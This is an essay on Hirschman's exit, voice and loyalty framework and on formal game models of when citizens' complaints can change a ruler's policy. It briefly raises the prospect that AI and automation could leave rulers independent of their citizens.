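# Exit, voice and loyalty when citizens have no leverage over their ruler

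## Hirschman's framework and the sources of citizens' leverage

In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert O. Hirschman (1915–2012) described how people respond when a firm, organization or state they deal with gets worse. They can leave (exit), or stay and complain in the hope of improvement (voice). Loyalty is an attachment that makes people slower to leave and more likely to speak up while they stay. Scholars have since applied the framework to emigration, party politics, schools and many other subjects. *Taking Voice Seriously*, a 2022 reassessment, puts the book's citations at over 30,000.

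In most of these applications, the people who leave or complain have some leverage over whoever is in charge. A firm needs customers, and a government needs workers and taxpayers and wants to avoid a revolution. The case is harder when a ruler needs nothing from its citizens and has no reason to fear them. They can still tell it what is going wrong, but they cannot punish it for ignoring them. This raises the question of whether telling it would be enough to change what it does.

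Artificial intelligence has made citizens' leverage over their rulers a current question. Several writers forecast that machines able to do most human work, including soldiering and policing, would leave governments with little need for their citizens' labour or taxes and little reason to fear a revolt. AI systems may also take over some of the governing, in which case citizens would be complaining to a machine.

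### How organizations that slip recover

Hirschman began by observing that firms and other organizations lapse all the time, often for no deep reason, and that many of these lapses are repairable. He asked what restores an organization's performance before the damage becomes permanent. The people in charge must learn that something is wrong and have a reason to fix it. When customers leave, falling revenue can provide both the information and the reason. Voice can also provide both, but how it does so is less obvious, and much of the later debate about Hirschman concerns this question.

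Part of the difficulty is that Hirschman defines voice in two ways. In the 1970 book, voice is any attempt to change an objectionable state of affairs from within, which includes anything from one customer's letter to a mass protest. His *Exit and voice* (2008), an entry in a dictionary of economics, defines exit as withdrawal from an unsatisfactory relationship and voice, more narrowly, as the attempt to improve the relationship "through communication". A letter fits both definitions. A general strike fits the second less clearly, because it communicates something but also stops services such as trains.

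Readers had even more trouble with loyalty. Hirschman meant an attachment that leads someone who could leave to stay and press for improvement. The political theorist Brian Barry complained in 1974 that this was an "ad hoc equation-filler", able to account for almost any outcome. Barry also pointed out, as *Taking Voice Seriously* recounts, that people choose separately whether to leave and whether to speak, so they can stay and keep quiet. Later game theorists adopted this point and used "loyalty" for that silent acceptance, which is nearly the opposite of Hirschman's meaning.

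Public Books' *Listen Closely* traces Hirschman's framework to his fieldwork in Nigeria, where he had studied a project for a book on the World Bank. The state railway carried groundnuts badly from the north of the country to ports hundreds of miles away. Lorries competed for the freight, even over distances at which a railway should have had a clear advantage. By the usual economic reasoning, this competition should have forced the railway to improve, but it had not. Hirschman's explanation was that the customers most likely to complain were the first to switch to lorries, and that their departure hardly troubled the railway's managers because the public treasury covered the losses.

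The treasury's role in the story is at least as important as the lesson readers usually take from it, that an easy exit drains away the people who would have complained. The railway was, to a small extent, an organization that did not need the people it served, so their departure did not hurt it. Without lorries, the stranded merchants would presumably have complained loudly, and their complaints would have had some force because they would have reached politicians who had their own reasons to worry about angry merchants.

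Hirschman valued voice for the information it carries as well as for its force. A manager who loses a customer learns at most that somebody was unhappy. If several suppliers are equally bad, the manager may not learn even that, because dissatisfied customers move among them and each supplier gains new customers as fast as it loses old ones. A customer who complains can say what went wrong, when, and what would help. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty: Further Reflections*, Hirschman (1974) gave the example of day care for small children, for which demand had grown before anyone knew how to provide it well. Neither parents nor the people running the centres could easily judge its quality, so the problem was less one of protecting the buyer than of "educating the producer". He thought voice valuable in such a situation "simply because the information it supplies is rich and detailed", whereas people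 who leave silently give no explanation. Similarly, he thought a patient with vague symptoms does better to help the family doctor search for an answer than to change doctors at the first disappointment.

This is the closest Hirschman came to describing a complaint that works by information alone. Such a complaint works only if the day-care provider or doctor wants to do the job well but does not know how.

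Easy exit can weaken this channel, as it did on the railway, and people who cannot leave seem to complain more. Hirschman cites a 1966 survey in Columbus, Ohio, in which John Orbell and Toru Uno asked residents what they meant to do about problems in their neighbourhoods. Black residents were more likely to choose political action than white residents of similar status in similar areas. Hirschman attributed this to segregated housing, which made it hard for them to move. The survey covered only what residents intended to do, so it does not show whether the city paid attention.

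But Hirschman also argued in his 1970 book that voice works better when people could leave, whether or not anyone mentions that possibility. Exit competes with voice for the most dissatisfied people, but the option to leave also gives more weight to those who stay and speak. Hirschman thought the balance between these effects depended on the organization. When a citizen has no way to leave, exit no longer competes with voice, but the citizen also loses the leverage that the option to leave would provide.

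### What a state loses when its citizens withdraw

From here on, leverage means the ability to make a ruler worse off by withholding something the ruler needs or by resisting the ruler. Hirschman did not list the sources of leverage, but the cases in his two essays on the state fall fairly naturally under three things a government ordinarily wants from its people: work, money and acquiescence.

In the late 1950s people were leaving Ireland, mostly for British cities, at a rate of about 15 per thousand inhabitants a year, the highest in a century. Hirschman (1978), in *Exit, Voice, and the State*, describes how emigration came to be seen as a dangerous loss rather than a relief from pressure at home. It became an election issue, and in 1958 a national plan to develop the economy and reduce emigration passed without opposition. Emigration fell in the 1960s, though Hirschman left open how much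 of this was due to the plan and how much to a weakening British economy. East Germany was losing people to the West in the same decade and was equally alarmed. Its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and the wall held until 1989, when flight and protest surged together. Of the two governments, only Ireland's responded to the loss of people by trying to make the country worth staying in.

Exit gives citizens leverage only if their ruler wants them to stay. In the nineteenth century, millions of Europeans left for America, and their governments were mostly content to see them go. Emigration never left expanding industries short of labour, and Hirschman notes that it removed many people who would otherwise have made trouble. A study of Italy in the decade before the First World War found a strong socialist vote and militant labour in provinces with little emigration, and the opposite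 where emigration was high. Authoritarian governments have often gone further and deported their opponents.

Money can leave a country without its owner, and the idea that this might restrain a government goes back to the eighteenth century. Montesquieu saw great promise in the bill of exchange, a written order to pay that let merchants move wealth across borders without moving coin. A king could not seize a bill already in Amsterdam as easily as he could seize land or a warehouse. In the passage that Hirschman quotes, Montesquieu wrote that rulers had since been "compelled to govern with greater wisdom than they themselves might have intended". Adam Smith made the same point about taxation. A landowner is tied to the country where the land lies, but an owner of capital who faces a burdensome tax or a prying inspector can move it abroad, depriving the sovereign of revenue and others of employment.

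Montesquieu's mechanism works by making arbitrary seizure unprofitable, so the ruler need not become kinder or better informed. It therefore serves whoever holds the movable wealth, and by 1978 Hirschman had become critical of it. He observed that capital often fled in response to taxes on the privileged or reforms meant to spread the gains of growth, and that the threat of flight could prevent such reforms. Workers and small farmers have no comparable leverage, because they can evade taxes or produce less but can rarely take the tax base with them if they leave.

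Citizens also have leverage because they can revolt. A successful revolt removes rulers from power and sometimes kills them, and even unsuccessful or merely possible revolts take resources to prevent. Hirschman treated the need for repression as the immediate consequence of shutting off both exit and voice, and he offered a rough theorem that a state can control only two of the three variables of exit, voice and the amount of repression. Fidel Castro suppressed voice in Cuba but did not want an all-powerful secret police, so he had to let hundreds of thousands of people leave, many of them skilled. Stalin closed off both exit and voice and ended up with repression on a scale that, in Hirschman's judgement, nobody had fully intended at the outset. After Stalin, the Soviet government kept the borders shut but limited the repression, and more dissent came into the open than it had planned for.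 Hirschman did not want to make too much of the theorem, and conceded that Castro had been lucky to have Miami so close.

These sources of leverage depend on one another. Taxes pay for the police, and police and soldiers are people who can refuse orders and who have families among the discontented. A ruler who still needed citizens to carry out repression would therefore remain vulnerable to them, even if oil wells or machines supplied everything else. Citizens lose all leverage only if the ruler can do without them as workers, taxpayers and enforcers at the same time.

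### Informing and threatening

A complaint can change what the person in charge believes, and it can also signal that ignoring it will have consequences. Suppose a tenant writes to a landlord who lives elsewhere that water is coming through the bedroom ceiling. The landlord didn't know about the leak, but does know that the tenant might move out, hold back rent, call a housing inspector or warn the next applicant, even if the letter mentions none of this. If the landlord sends a plumber, the repair alone doesn't show whether the news or the prospect of trouble prompted it.

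When a tenant writes to a landlord about a leak and a plumber comes, nobody can tell from that alone whether the letter worked by informing the landlord or by putting pressure on him. Most real complaints are similarly ambiguous. A petition with ten thousand signatures reports a grievance and also shows that ten thousand people can organize. A newspaper exposé tells both the minister and the voters what is happening in the prisons. To separate the two effects, one would have to find or create a situation in which one of them is missing. If the landlord has a long waiting list, the lease forbids withholding rent and there is no inspector, the tenant has no leverage, so a visit from the plumber would show that information was enough. If the landlord has known about the leak for months and sends the plumber only after the tenant mentions a lawyer, the pressure explains the repair.

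Backed voice is voice with a credible threat behind it, meaning a threat that the complainer would have reason to carry out if ignored. Information-only voice can change what the ruler believes but not what the ruler stands to lose. The two can be hard to separate, because a ruler may want to learn how dangerous its subjects are. *Taking Voice Seriously* discusses a dictator who wonders whether it is safe to raise the price of water fivefold. The sensible course is to raise it in steps and watch for the first signs of organized protest. The early protesters do supply information, and the dictator may well pull back long before anyone could topple the government. But that information is a warning of revolt, and a dictator whom a revolt could not hurt could ignore it and keep raising the price.

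Hirschman's favourite example of voice succeeding where exit was impossible came from American party politics. A standard theory of elections predicted that parties would court voters in the middle and ignore their most committed members, who had nowhere else to go. Instead, the Republicans nominated Barry Goldwater in 1964 and the Democrats nominated George McGovern in 1972, both from well outside the centre. Hirschman concluded that power also grows out of voice, and that people with no exit will use it with special energy. That seems right, but these members had plenty of leverage even without an exit, because they could vote at conventions and their parties depended on them for money and unpaid labour. Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, later built a formal game in which voice moves a government only if it is backed by a credible threat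 of exit.

Hirschman's work suggests that people with no leverage might still complain, even though complaining takes time and can be dangerous. The wave of American protest in 1970, after the invasion of Cambodia and the shooting of students at Kent State University, convinced him that people sometimes experience political action as a reward in itself. Working for a good policy, he wrote in the 1974 essay, can be the next best thing to having it. He expected this chiefly where a public interest is at stake. Customers who dislike the taste of a food product will quietly switch brands, for example, but a health hazard will make some of them speak out. Part of his explanation was that nobody knows how much protest it takes to change a policy, so each person can believe that one more voice might tip it. That belief would be hard to keep up under a ruler that had visibly ignored every complaint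 for twenty years.

### Three kinds of ruler

Whether information alone can change a ruler's conduct depends on what the ruler wants. An optimizing ruler, human or machine, chooses whatever it believes will best serve its own objective. Voice that only conveys information can change such a ruler's beliefs but not its objective, so it can change the ruler's conduct only if the ruler would prefer to act differently once better informed.

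Hirschman's work offers a reason why even an indifferent ruler, one that gives its citizens' welfare no weight, should listen to them. In his 1970 book, he counted the loss of feedback as the main cost of suppressing exit and voice. In his 1974 essay, drawing on the political scientist Stein Rokkan, he added that every organization needs some minimum of both to learn how it is performing. But an organization judges its performance against its own goals. A railway that mishandles groundnuts is failing at what railways are for, whereas a ruler that lives off automated industry might meet its own goals while its citizens go hungry, and it would not see a report of their hunger as evidence of failure. Similarly, a landlord who cares only about the building will thank a tenant for reporting a leak that is rotting the joists but do nothing about a cold bedroom. Feedback therefore helps the citizens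 of an indifferent ruler only if they know something it can use for its own purposes and they benefit when it acts on that knowledge.

A partly aligned ruler gives its citizens' welfare some weight, alongside aims that conflict with it, such as a larger army or faster growth. Complaints are useful to this ruler because it would change a policy if it learned that the policy was doing enough harm. Citizens who know this have a reason to exaggerate, and a ruler who knows that has a reason to discount what they say. Whether a complaint changes policy therefore depends on how much of it the ruler believes when nobody can check the facts, and on whether that is enough to outweigh the ruler's other aims.

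The third ruler is well-meaning but mistaken. It gives citizens' welfare full weight but is partly wrong about what welfare requires. It resembles the day-care provider, except that it has an army. In principle citizens don't need to threaten it, because a convincing account of the mistake is reason enough for it to stop. Hirschman's own outlook in the 1960s seems to have been close to this; Public Books describes him as assuming that governments and firms would heed the citizens who were agitating for change. But the ruler may be too confident in its own judgement. If it is sure that a policy is good for people, it can take their complaints as proof that they have not yet understood the policy, and press on. Whether complaints work therefore depends on whether the ruler doubts itself enough to count them as evidence of its own error.

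## Game models in which voice works only with a threat behind it

The game theorists who formalized Hirschman's scheme mostly replaced the well-meaning ruler with one that has deliberately taken something from a citizen and wants to keep it. The simplest of their games, in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, has two players and at most three moves.

### The game and its solution

The game starts after the ruler has taken a benefit from the citizen, such as a civil right or money through a new tax. The benefit is worth 1, which sets the unit of measurement. The citizen moves first. She can exit, which covers anything that denies the ruler her support, such as emigrating, moving her savings, working less or voting for somebody else. Exit gives her E, the value of her best alternative. She can stay and say nothing, which Clark, Golder and Golder call loyalty, and which gives her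 0. Or she can speak, which lowers her payoff by c because of the time, effort and danger involved. If she speaks, the ruler either returns the benefit or ignores her. If the ruler ignores her, she chooses between exiting and staying.

A citizen who stays is worth L to the ruler because she invests, pays taxes or helps keep the ruler in power. This is in addition to anything the ruler has taken from her. The table gives the payoffs, first in general and then for L = 2, E = 0.3 and c = 0.2.

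| What happens | Citizen gets | Ruler gets | In the example (citizen, ruler) |
|---|---|---|---|
| She exits at once | E | 1 | 0.3, 1 |
| She stays silent | 0 | 1 + L | 0, 3 |
| She speaks and the ruler gives way | 1 − c | L | 0.8, 2 |
| She speaks, the ruler ignores her, she exits | E − c | 1 | 0.1, 1 |
| She speaks, the ruler ignores her, she stays | −c | 1 + L | −0.2, 3 |

The solution starts at the end of the game, with a citizen whom the ruler has just ignored. She has already lost c by speaking, so c no longer affects her choice, and she leaves if E is above 0. The ruler can foresee this. If she is going to stay anyway, ignoring her brings it 1 + L and giving way brings only L, so it ignores her however valuable she is. If she is going to leave, ignoring her brings 1 and giving way brings L, so it gives way only if L is above 1. The ruler therefore gives way only if E is above 0 and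 L is above 1. The citizen foresees this, so she speaks only when both conditions hold and she gets at least as much from speaking (1 − c) as from leaving at once (E).

Both conditions hold in the example. If the ruler ignored the citizen, she would leave, because leaving would give her 0.1 and staying would give her −0.2. The ruler would then get 1 instead of the 2 it gets by returning the benefit, so it returns the benefit. The citizen therefore speaks, which gives her 0.8, compared with 0.3 for leaving without speaking and 0 for staying silent.

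If L falls to 0.5 and the other numbers stay the same, her threat is still credible, and carrying it out would still hurt the ruler, leaving it with 1 instead of 1.5. But returning the benefit would leave the ruler with only 0.5, so it would rather lose her. She expects this, so she leaves without paying the cost of speaking and gets 0.3.

If L returns to 2 and E falls to 0, the ruler values the citizen at twice what it took from her but still has no reason to give way. Once the ruler has ignored her, she gets −0.2 whether she leaves or stays. Clark, Golder and Golder assume that she then stays, though the assumption would be unnecessary if E were slightly below 0. The ruler gets 3 by ignoring her, because it keeps both the benefit and the citizen, and would get only 2 by giving way. She therefore says nothing, because speaking would lower her payoff by 0.2 and change nothing.

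In the paper's terms, a ruler is dependent on this citizen if L is above 1 and autonomous from her otherwise. An autonomous ruler can still lose something when she leaves. With L = 0.5, it loses less than it would by granting the concession. If she had asked for something smaller, such as a clinic staying open an hour longer, which lowered the ruler's payoff by only 0.01, an L of 0.5 would have been ample. Small requests therefore fail only when a ruler is almost indifferent to whether its citizens stay. Clark, Golder and Golder keep L above 0 throughout, but by the same arithmetic, a ruler with L = 0 refuses any request that would lower its payoff.

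A second version of the game, about taxes, shows where L might come from. The ruler has raised the tax on a citizen's income from a low rate to a high one. If she withdraws her investment, the ruler collects the high tax once and nothing afterwards. If the ruler returns to the low rate, it collects the smaller sum every year. If δ is the value today of a unit of money due next year, the ruler returns to the low rate when δ is at least 1 minus the ratio of the low rate to the high one. With rates of 20 and 50 percent, δ has to be at least 0.6, so a sufficiently impatient ruler will collect the 50 percent once and let her withdraw.

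Clark, Golder and Golder also argue that oil revenue makes rulers autonomous. This doesn't follow from their tax formula alone, because a steady oil income would add the same amount to the ruler's payoff whatever the ruler did, so the threshold would stay the same. To show that oil weakens the taxpayer, they must also assume, plausibly, that a ruler without oil would be in real trouble if it lost her money, for instance because it couldn't pay its soldiers.

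### Threats that nobody has to make

Clark, Golder and Golder add an opening move in which the ruler decides whether to take the benefit, since a dependent ruler would seem to have no reason to take something it will have to return. In this version, a dependent ruler takes nothing from a citizen who can credibly threaten to leave. An autonomous ruler always takes the benefit, and the citizen leaves if she has somewhere better to go and accepts the loss if she doesn't. No citizen uses voice in any of the solutions, because those with leverage don't need to and the others would be wasting their effort.

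*Taking Voice Seriously* uses the Wallenberg family as an illustration. The family reportedly controlled 40 percent of the Swedish stock market in the late 1990s, and its motto is *Esse non videri*, "To be, not to be seen". In the paper's retelling, even Social Democratic governments kept taxes on invested capital low because the family could have taken its capital abroad, and the family didn't have to ask for this publicly.

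Complaints are therefore poor evidence of who has power. A population may be quiet because it is getting what it wants or because it has given up, and counting petitions doesn't show which. A ruler who ignores a captive population may even depend on it heavily, and nobody will find out until people can leave, as happened when East Germany's border opened in 1989.

In the extended game, voice also harms the ruler, but this doesn't make the ruler any more likely to give way, because the harm is already done by the time the ruler decides. A march that blocks the capital for an afternoon is over by evening whatever the ministers do. But a blockade that will last until they give way works in the same way as a threat to leave, because they can end the damage by conceding.

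### Voice as a seat at the bargaining table

Gehlbach (2006) defines voice more specifically in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*. In his game, citizens can organize at a cost w, which forces the ruler to bargain with them over a policy x between 0 and 1. The policy gives citizens x and the ruler 1 − x. If the citizens leave, they get qC and the ruler gets qL. These add up to less than 1, so some policy is always better for both sides than exit. The surplus from preventing exit is 1 − qC − qL.

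The ruler makes unorganized citizens a single take-it-or-leave-it offer of qC, just enough to keep them. Organized citizens get qC plus half the surplus, for a total of (1 + qC − qL)/2. Citizens organize if w is less than half the surplus.

Suppose qC is 0.3 and qL is 0.2. The surplus is 0.5, so citizens get 0.3 if they are unorganized and 0.55 if they organize, and organizing is worthwhile at any cost below 0.25. If the ruler learns to manage better without them and qL rises to 0.6, the surplus shrinks to 0.1 and organizing is worth only 0.05. At 0.7 there is no surplus to bargain over. Gehlbach points to Russian workers in the 1990s, who often accepted long wage delays without striking. The worst delays were at firms that dominated the local labour market. These firms had little to fear from workers leaving, so their workers could expect to win little by bargaining and had little reason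 to organize.

*Taking Voice Seriously* interprets both models as showing that voice has no power without the ability to exit. That is a little too strong for Gehlbach's model. If qC is 0, so that citizens would gain nothing by leaving, and qL stays at 0.2, citizens who organize still get 0.4. In Clark, Golder and Golder's game, a citizen whose alternative is worth 0 gets nothing. Gehlbach assumes that citizens can hold out for a share of what their departure would destroy, even if leaving would do them no good, while Clark, Golder and Golder assume that the ruler would not believe such a threat. Real strikers sometimes hold out after it has stopped benefiting them, so neither assumption is obviously right. Both models imply that a ruler who loses nothing when citizens leave has no reason to make concessions to keep them.

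Gehlbach's version also shows when exit strengthens voice and when it weakens it, the two effects Hirschman described. A better alternative gives citizens who have already organized more bargaining power, but it makes others less likely to organize, because unorganized citizens gain the full value of any improvement in qC and organized citizens gain only half. Rulers always gain by making it harder to organize, but closing the border can help or hurt them, because people who cannot leave will settle for less but are also more likely to organize. Loyalty in Hirschman's sense can help or hurt citizens. An attachment that makes leaving painful lowers qC and leaves them worse off, even if it leads them to organize. An attachment that makes them more willing to fight to improve their country lowers w and can only help them.

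### Concessions made under threat

In the models so far, the ruler's dependence on its citizens is fixed. But a ruler may need its citizens this year and expect not to need them later, and then the problem is whether they can rely on what it promises now. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson modeled this problem for the case in which citizens' leverage is the threat of revolt.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2024) contains a small model of the problem. As a numerical example, suppose everybody owns an asset that earns 10 in the formal economy or 6 in the informal one. The ruling elite can tax away all of ordinary people's formal income but only half of their informal income, and it sets the tax after people have decided where to put their assets. Ordinary people know the elite will take all it can, so they put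 their assets in the informal economy and keep 3. They could instead revolt, which always succeeds but destroys part of the economy. If 20 percent of the economy would survive, a revolt would leave each of them with 2, so they put up with the elite. If 40 percent would survive, they would each have 4, so they revolt unless something changes.

In the dangerous case, the elite would like to promise a moderate tax. Any rate that left people with a little more than 4 would keep them at home, and the elite would stay rich. But once people had moved their assets into the formal economy, the elite would do best to take everything. Everyone knows this, so the only offer people will believe is the vote. The elite gives them the vote, they set taxes to zero, and everyone earns 10, up from 3. The increase is so large because the elite can't credibly offer anything in between, which economists call a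 commitment problem.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the poor can threaten revolt only in some years, and the chance of this in any given year is q. The rich can calm them in those years by sharing income, but they stop sharing as soon as the threat passes. If chances to revolt are rare, the poor will not give one up in exchange for a single good year, and the rich have to extend the vote. If chances are frequent, the poor can expect the rich to share again soon, and the rich can buy peace while keeping power. A well-organized poor population, which has frequent chances to revolt, is therefore less likely to get the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson use this result to explain why Germany, with by far the largest left-wing party in Europe, had a welfare state long before it had a democratic government, while Britain and France widened the vote with much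 weaker socialist movements.

The boundary between rare and frequent threats needs some caution. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) corrected the proposition in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that contains it, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) commented on the correction. The Academy's small model doesn't use this boundary, so the commitment problem doesn't depend on it.

British history fits the story fairly well. Earl Grey told Parliament in 1831 that he wanted reform in order "to prevent the necessity of revolution", after two decades that included the Luddite riots, the Peterloo massacre and the Swing riots. The Reform Act followed in 1832. Lord John Russell tried several times in the 1850s to widen the vote further, but the House of Commons saw no danger and wasn't interested. After a slump and the Hyde Park riots of 1866, Parliament passed an act in 1867 that increased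 the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that changing values, rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class also played a part. The Academy reports that democratic reforms elsewhere tend to follow economic downturns and mass mobilization. But Clark, Golder and Golder cite research that found signs of conflict between rich and poor in only half of the transitions in the most recent wave of democratization, and they think the middle class, with its movable assets, mattered more.

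The 2000 model assumes that nobody can take the vote back, which is its weak point for citizens whose leverage is about to disappear. Acemoglu and Robinson defend the assumption briefly, arguing that it is difficult to exclude people once they have votes and parties. But in their own account of France, all men got the vote in 1849, new restrictions took it from 2.8 million of them in 1850, and Louis Napoleon seized power in 1851. *Theory of Political Transitions* also mentions Latin American coups that soldiers carried out specifically to reduce redistribution.

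An institution can thus preserve a concession after the threat has passed, but only if the concession remains hard to undo. Where threats recur, the next one may protect it. If citizens are about to lose their leverage for good, they have to secure the concession in institutions beforehand, and those institutions then have to hold with no future revolt to defend them. The model assumes that they would. Clark, Golder and Golder describe a similar problem involving exit. A ruler who may later become autonomous cannot credibly promise to keep listening, and investors who realize this may pull out early.

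### People with no way out

*Taking Voice Seriously* objects that these models treat citizens as already organized, or as able to organize with a known degree of difficulty. Getting people to act together is most of politics, and they do so most readily when they cannot leave.

The mechanism is a tipping point. In the model, a protest succeeds with little harm to anyone if most people join, and fails painfully if few do. Everyone staying at home and everyone turning out are therefore both stable outcomes, and which one happens depends on what people expect their neighbours to do. A sudden hardship that nobody can avoid, such as a steep rise in the price of water or petrol, can shift everyone's expectations at once. People also coordinate more easily when they know their neighbours well, as they do in places that few people leave. When exit is possible but difficult, the threat of it is too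 weak to frighten the government, yet enough people leave to keep the rest from organizing. *Taking Voice Seriously* therefore predicts that governments will respond when leaving is very easy or nearly impossible, and neglect their citizens across a wide range in between.

*Valuing Exit Options* (Bednar 2006) finds a similar dip in a different way. The members of a federation all gain if everyone keeps to the rules, but each is tempted to cheat a little, and the threat of retaliation from the others restrains them. Retaliating also hurts those who do it. A member that could do tolerably well outside the union may leave rather than retaliate, so only mild punishments remain credible and cheating grows. In one of Bednar's examples, three governments each hold back a ninth of what they owe. By the same formula, halving the punishment would make it two ninths. Bednar concludes that if a thriving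 union is better than independence, its members should make leaving as unattractive as they can.

The objection is right that a citizen's leverage isn't fixed, but citizens don't automatically gain leverage by acting together. Suppose a thousand people have each lost a benefit worth 1 and are each worth 0.5 to the ruler. If they organize and nothing else changes, the ruler would lose 1,000 by giving way and 500 by losing all of them, so it ignores them as a group just as it would have ignored each of them alone. Organizing helps when a joint withdrawal does more damage than the same number of separate ones. A railway can cover for one missing signalman, but the trains stop if all the signalmen stay away. Organizing can also supply the other condition, a credible threat, because someone with nowhere to go alone may gain a lot by joining a revolt that is likely to win.

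If the ruler no longer needs signalmen or fears revolt, being trapped still brings people together, and they may turn out in larger numbers than ever. But if the ruler would be no worse off after losing one or all of them, the size of the crowd doesn't affect what it does. Bednar's argument fails in this case too, because closing the exit helps the members of a federation only through their power to punish one another. *Taking Voice Seriously* accepts that when the ruler gains exactly what the citizens lose and everyone is fully informed, an organized group still has to threaten rebellion or desertion at the polls.

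Its remaining argument is that real governments are not fully informed and often share some interests with the governed. They don't always know who could organize against them, and short peasant rebellions have sometimes won lower taxes by showing them. Like the early protests over the price of water, these rebellions work as warnings of revolt. Other information can influence a ruler without a threat. *Taking Voice Seriously* describes a 2020 study of agricultural societies by Ahmed and Stasavage, who found that rulers were more likely to set up councils where it was hard to judge from outside how much tax the peasants could bear, for example because the soil varied from place to place. A council member who reports that a village is eating its seed corn isn't threatening anybody. The ruler listens because it still needs what the village grows and wants to tax next year's harvest.

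### What the ruler already knows

In the basic game of Clark, Golder and Golder, nobody could make such a report, because the ruler already knows everything that matters: what it gains from the policy, how much it would miss the citizen, and whether she would really leave. A complaint therefore gives it no new information. The assumption that the ruler knows all this contributes as much to the result as the payoffs do. Clark, Golder and Golder openly say they replaced Hirschman's accidental lapses, which the people in charge would want to repair, with a deliberate choice.

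Two variants of the basic game relax this assumption. In the first, the citizen doesn't know whether the ruler depends on her. She may then complain, learn that the ruler doesn't depend on her, and leave. This explains why people complain to governments that ignore them, which nobody would do in the basic game, but an autonomous ruler still has no reason to change course.

In the second model, the ruler doesn't know whether the citizen has anywhere to go. Citizens with and without good alternatives may both speak up, and the ruler cannot tell them apart. Suppose it thinks a citizen who speaks up would leave with probability p if ignored. Giving way brings the ruler L. Ignoring her brings 1 for certain, plus L if she is bluffing, which is 1 + (1 − p)L on average. The ruler therefore gives way if pL is at least 1. With L at 2, a probability of 0.5 is enough, and citizens with no alternative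 get their benefit back by being mistaken for people who have one. Clark, Golder and Golder therefore advise such citizens to be careful not to reveal that they have no alternative. With L at 0.5, p would have to be at least 2, which is impossible, so an autonomous ruler will ignore the citizen however likely it thinks she is to leave.

In both extensions, the players are unsure about each other's leverage, but the ruler always knows what its own policy does. Suppose instead that the ruler believes the policy brings it an amount b equal to 1, when b is actually below 0. Perhaps the new tax is ruining the trade that pays for everything else, or perhaps the ruler cares about the people it is hurting and hasn't noticed the harm. Suppose also that the citizen has no exit and the ruler doesn't need her, so E and L are both 0. Keeping the policy then brings the ruler b and dropping it brings 0,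 so a ruler that learned the truth would drop the policy without being threatened.

The government would have to believe her, though, and a citizen who wants her benefit back will call the policy a mistake whether or not it is one. Gehlbach noted that his own model leaves out what citizens privately know, and thought that a model including it would still need some conflict of interest to be worth building. Without one, leaders could rely on cheap talk, meaning messages that require no sacrifice, prove nothing and bind nobody. They could simply ask people to judge their performance, as Ed Koch did when he was mayor of New York.

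## Models in which voice carries only information

A ruler can easily ask people how a policy is going, as Koch did, but the answers help only if the ruler can believe them. Crawford and Sobel (1982) built the standard model of this problem in *Strategic Information Transmission*. Somebody who knows the facts sends a message to somebody who doesn't, who then makes a decision that affects both. The message is cheap talk, meaning that the sender faces no direct penalty for lying. Economists and political scientists have used the model to study credit ratings, stock reports and legislative debate. It also fits a citizen reporting to a ruler whom she cannot reward, punish or leave.

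### A citizen who wants slightly more than the ruler would give

Suppose a district is short of water. The citizen knows how severe the drought is. The ruler knows only that the severity, t, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The ruler chooses an amount of extra water, a, and wants to send exactly t. Its loss is (a − t)², so a large error hurts it much more than a small one. The citizen wants a little more, t + b, where b measures how far apart their interests are. Her loss is (a − t − b)².

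If b = 0.05 and the ruler believed every figure the citizen gave, she would report t + 0.05 and get exactly what she wanted. A ruler that expected this would subtract 0.05, so she would add 0.10, and the ruler would learn to subtract 0.10. However much the ruler subtracts, she wants to add 0.05 more. She therefore cannot convey the exact figure, even though she and the ruler nearly agree about what to do with it.

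The citizen can convey something vaguer. Suppose she says only that the drought is mild, moderate or severe, and the ruler sends the midpoint of the range of water needs that each word stands for. If the drought is mild, she may tell the truth, because she would like to exaggerate only slightly, and calling it moderate would bring far more water than she wants.

This works only if the ranges are the right size. A citizen on the border between two words must be equally happy with either, or people near the border would all pick the same one. The amount she wants, t + b, must therefore lie halfway between the amounts the two words would get her. *Cheap Talk* (Dean, 2017) derives from this that each range must be 4b longer than the one below it.

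With b = 0.05, each range is 0.2 longer than the last. Ranges of 2/15, 5/15 and 8/15 fill the space from 0 to 1, so the cut points are 2/15 and 7/15, and the ruler sends 1/15, 3/10 or 11/15. At the lower cut point the drought is about 0.133 and the citizen wants about 0.183, which is halfway between the two smaller amounts the ruler sends, 0.067 and 0.3. A fourth range would not fit, because even if the shortest range had no length, the other three would total 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2.

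The citizen's messages can distinguish N ranges of t only if 2bN(N − 1) is below 1. Two ranges require b below 0.25, so when b is 0.25 or more she can convey nothing. For several values of b, the table gives the most she can convey and the share of the ruler's expected loss from not knowing t that her messages remove.

| b | Most messages the ruler can tell apart | Cut points | Share of the ruler's loss removed |
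|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 27% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 63% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 2/15, 7/15 | 81% |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 96% |

The ranges are widest at the top, so the neediest districts can convey their need least precisely. With b = 0.05, a district at 0.5 and a district at 1 send the same message and get the same water. With b = 0.2, the ruler can tell only whether a district needs almost nothing or needs more than that.

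Exaggeration also fails to get citizens more water on average. The ruler allows for exaggeration, so it sends an average of 0.5 whether or not citizens exaggerate, but when they do, it sends too much to some districts and too little to others. With b = 0.05, a citizen's expected loss is more than seven times what it would be if she were unable to lie. She would give up the ability to lie before learning how dry her district is, but once she knows, she cannot convince the ruler that she has given it up.

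Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found mistakes in the original proof that such arrangements exist, but confirmed the theorem with a correct proof.

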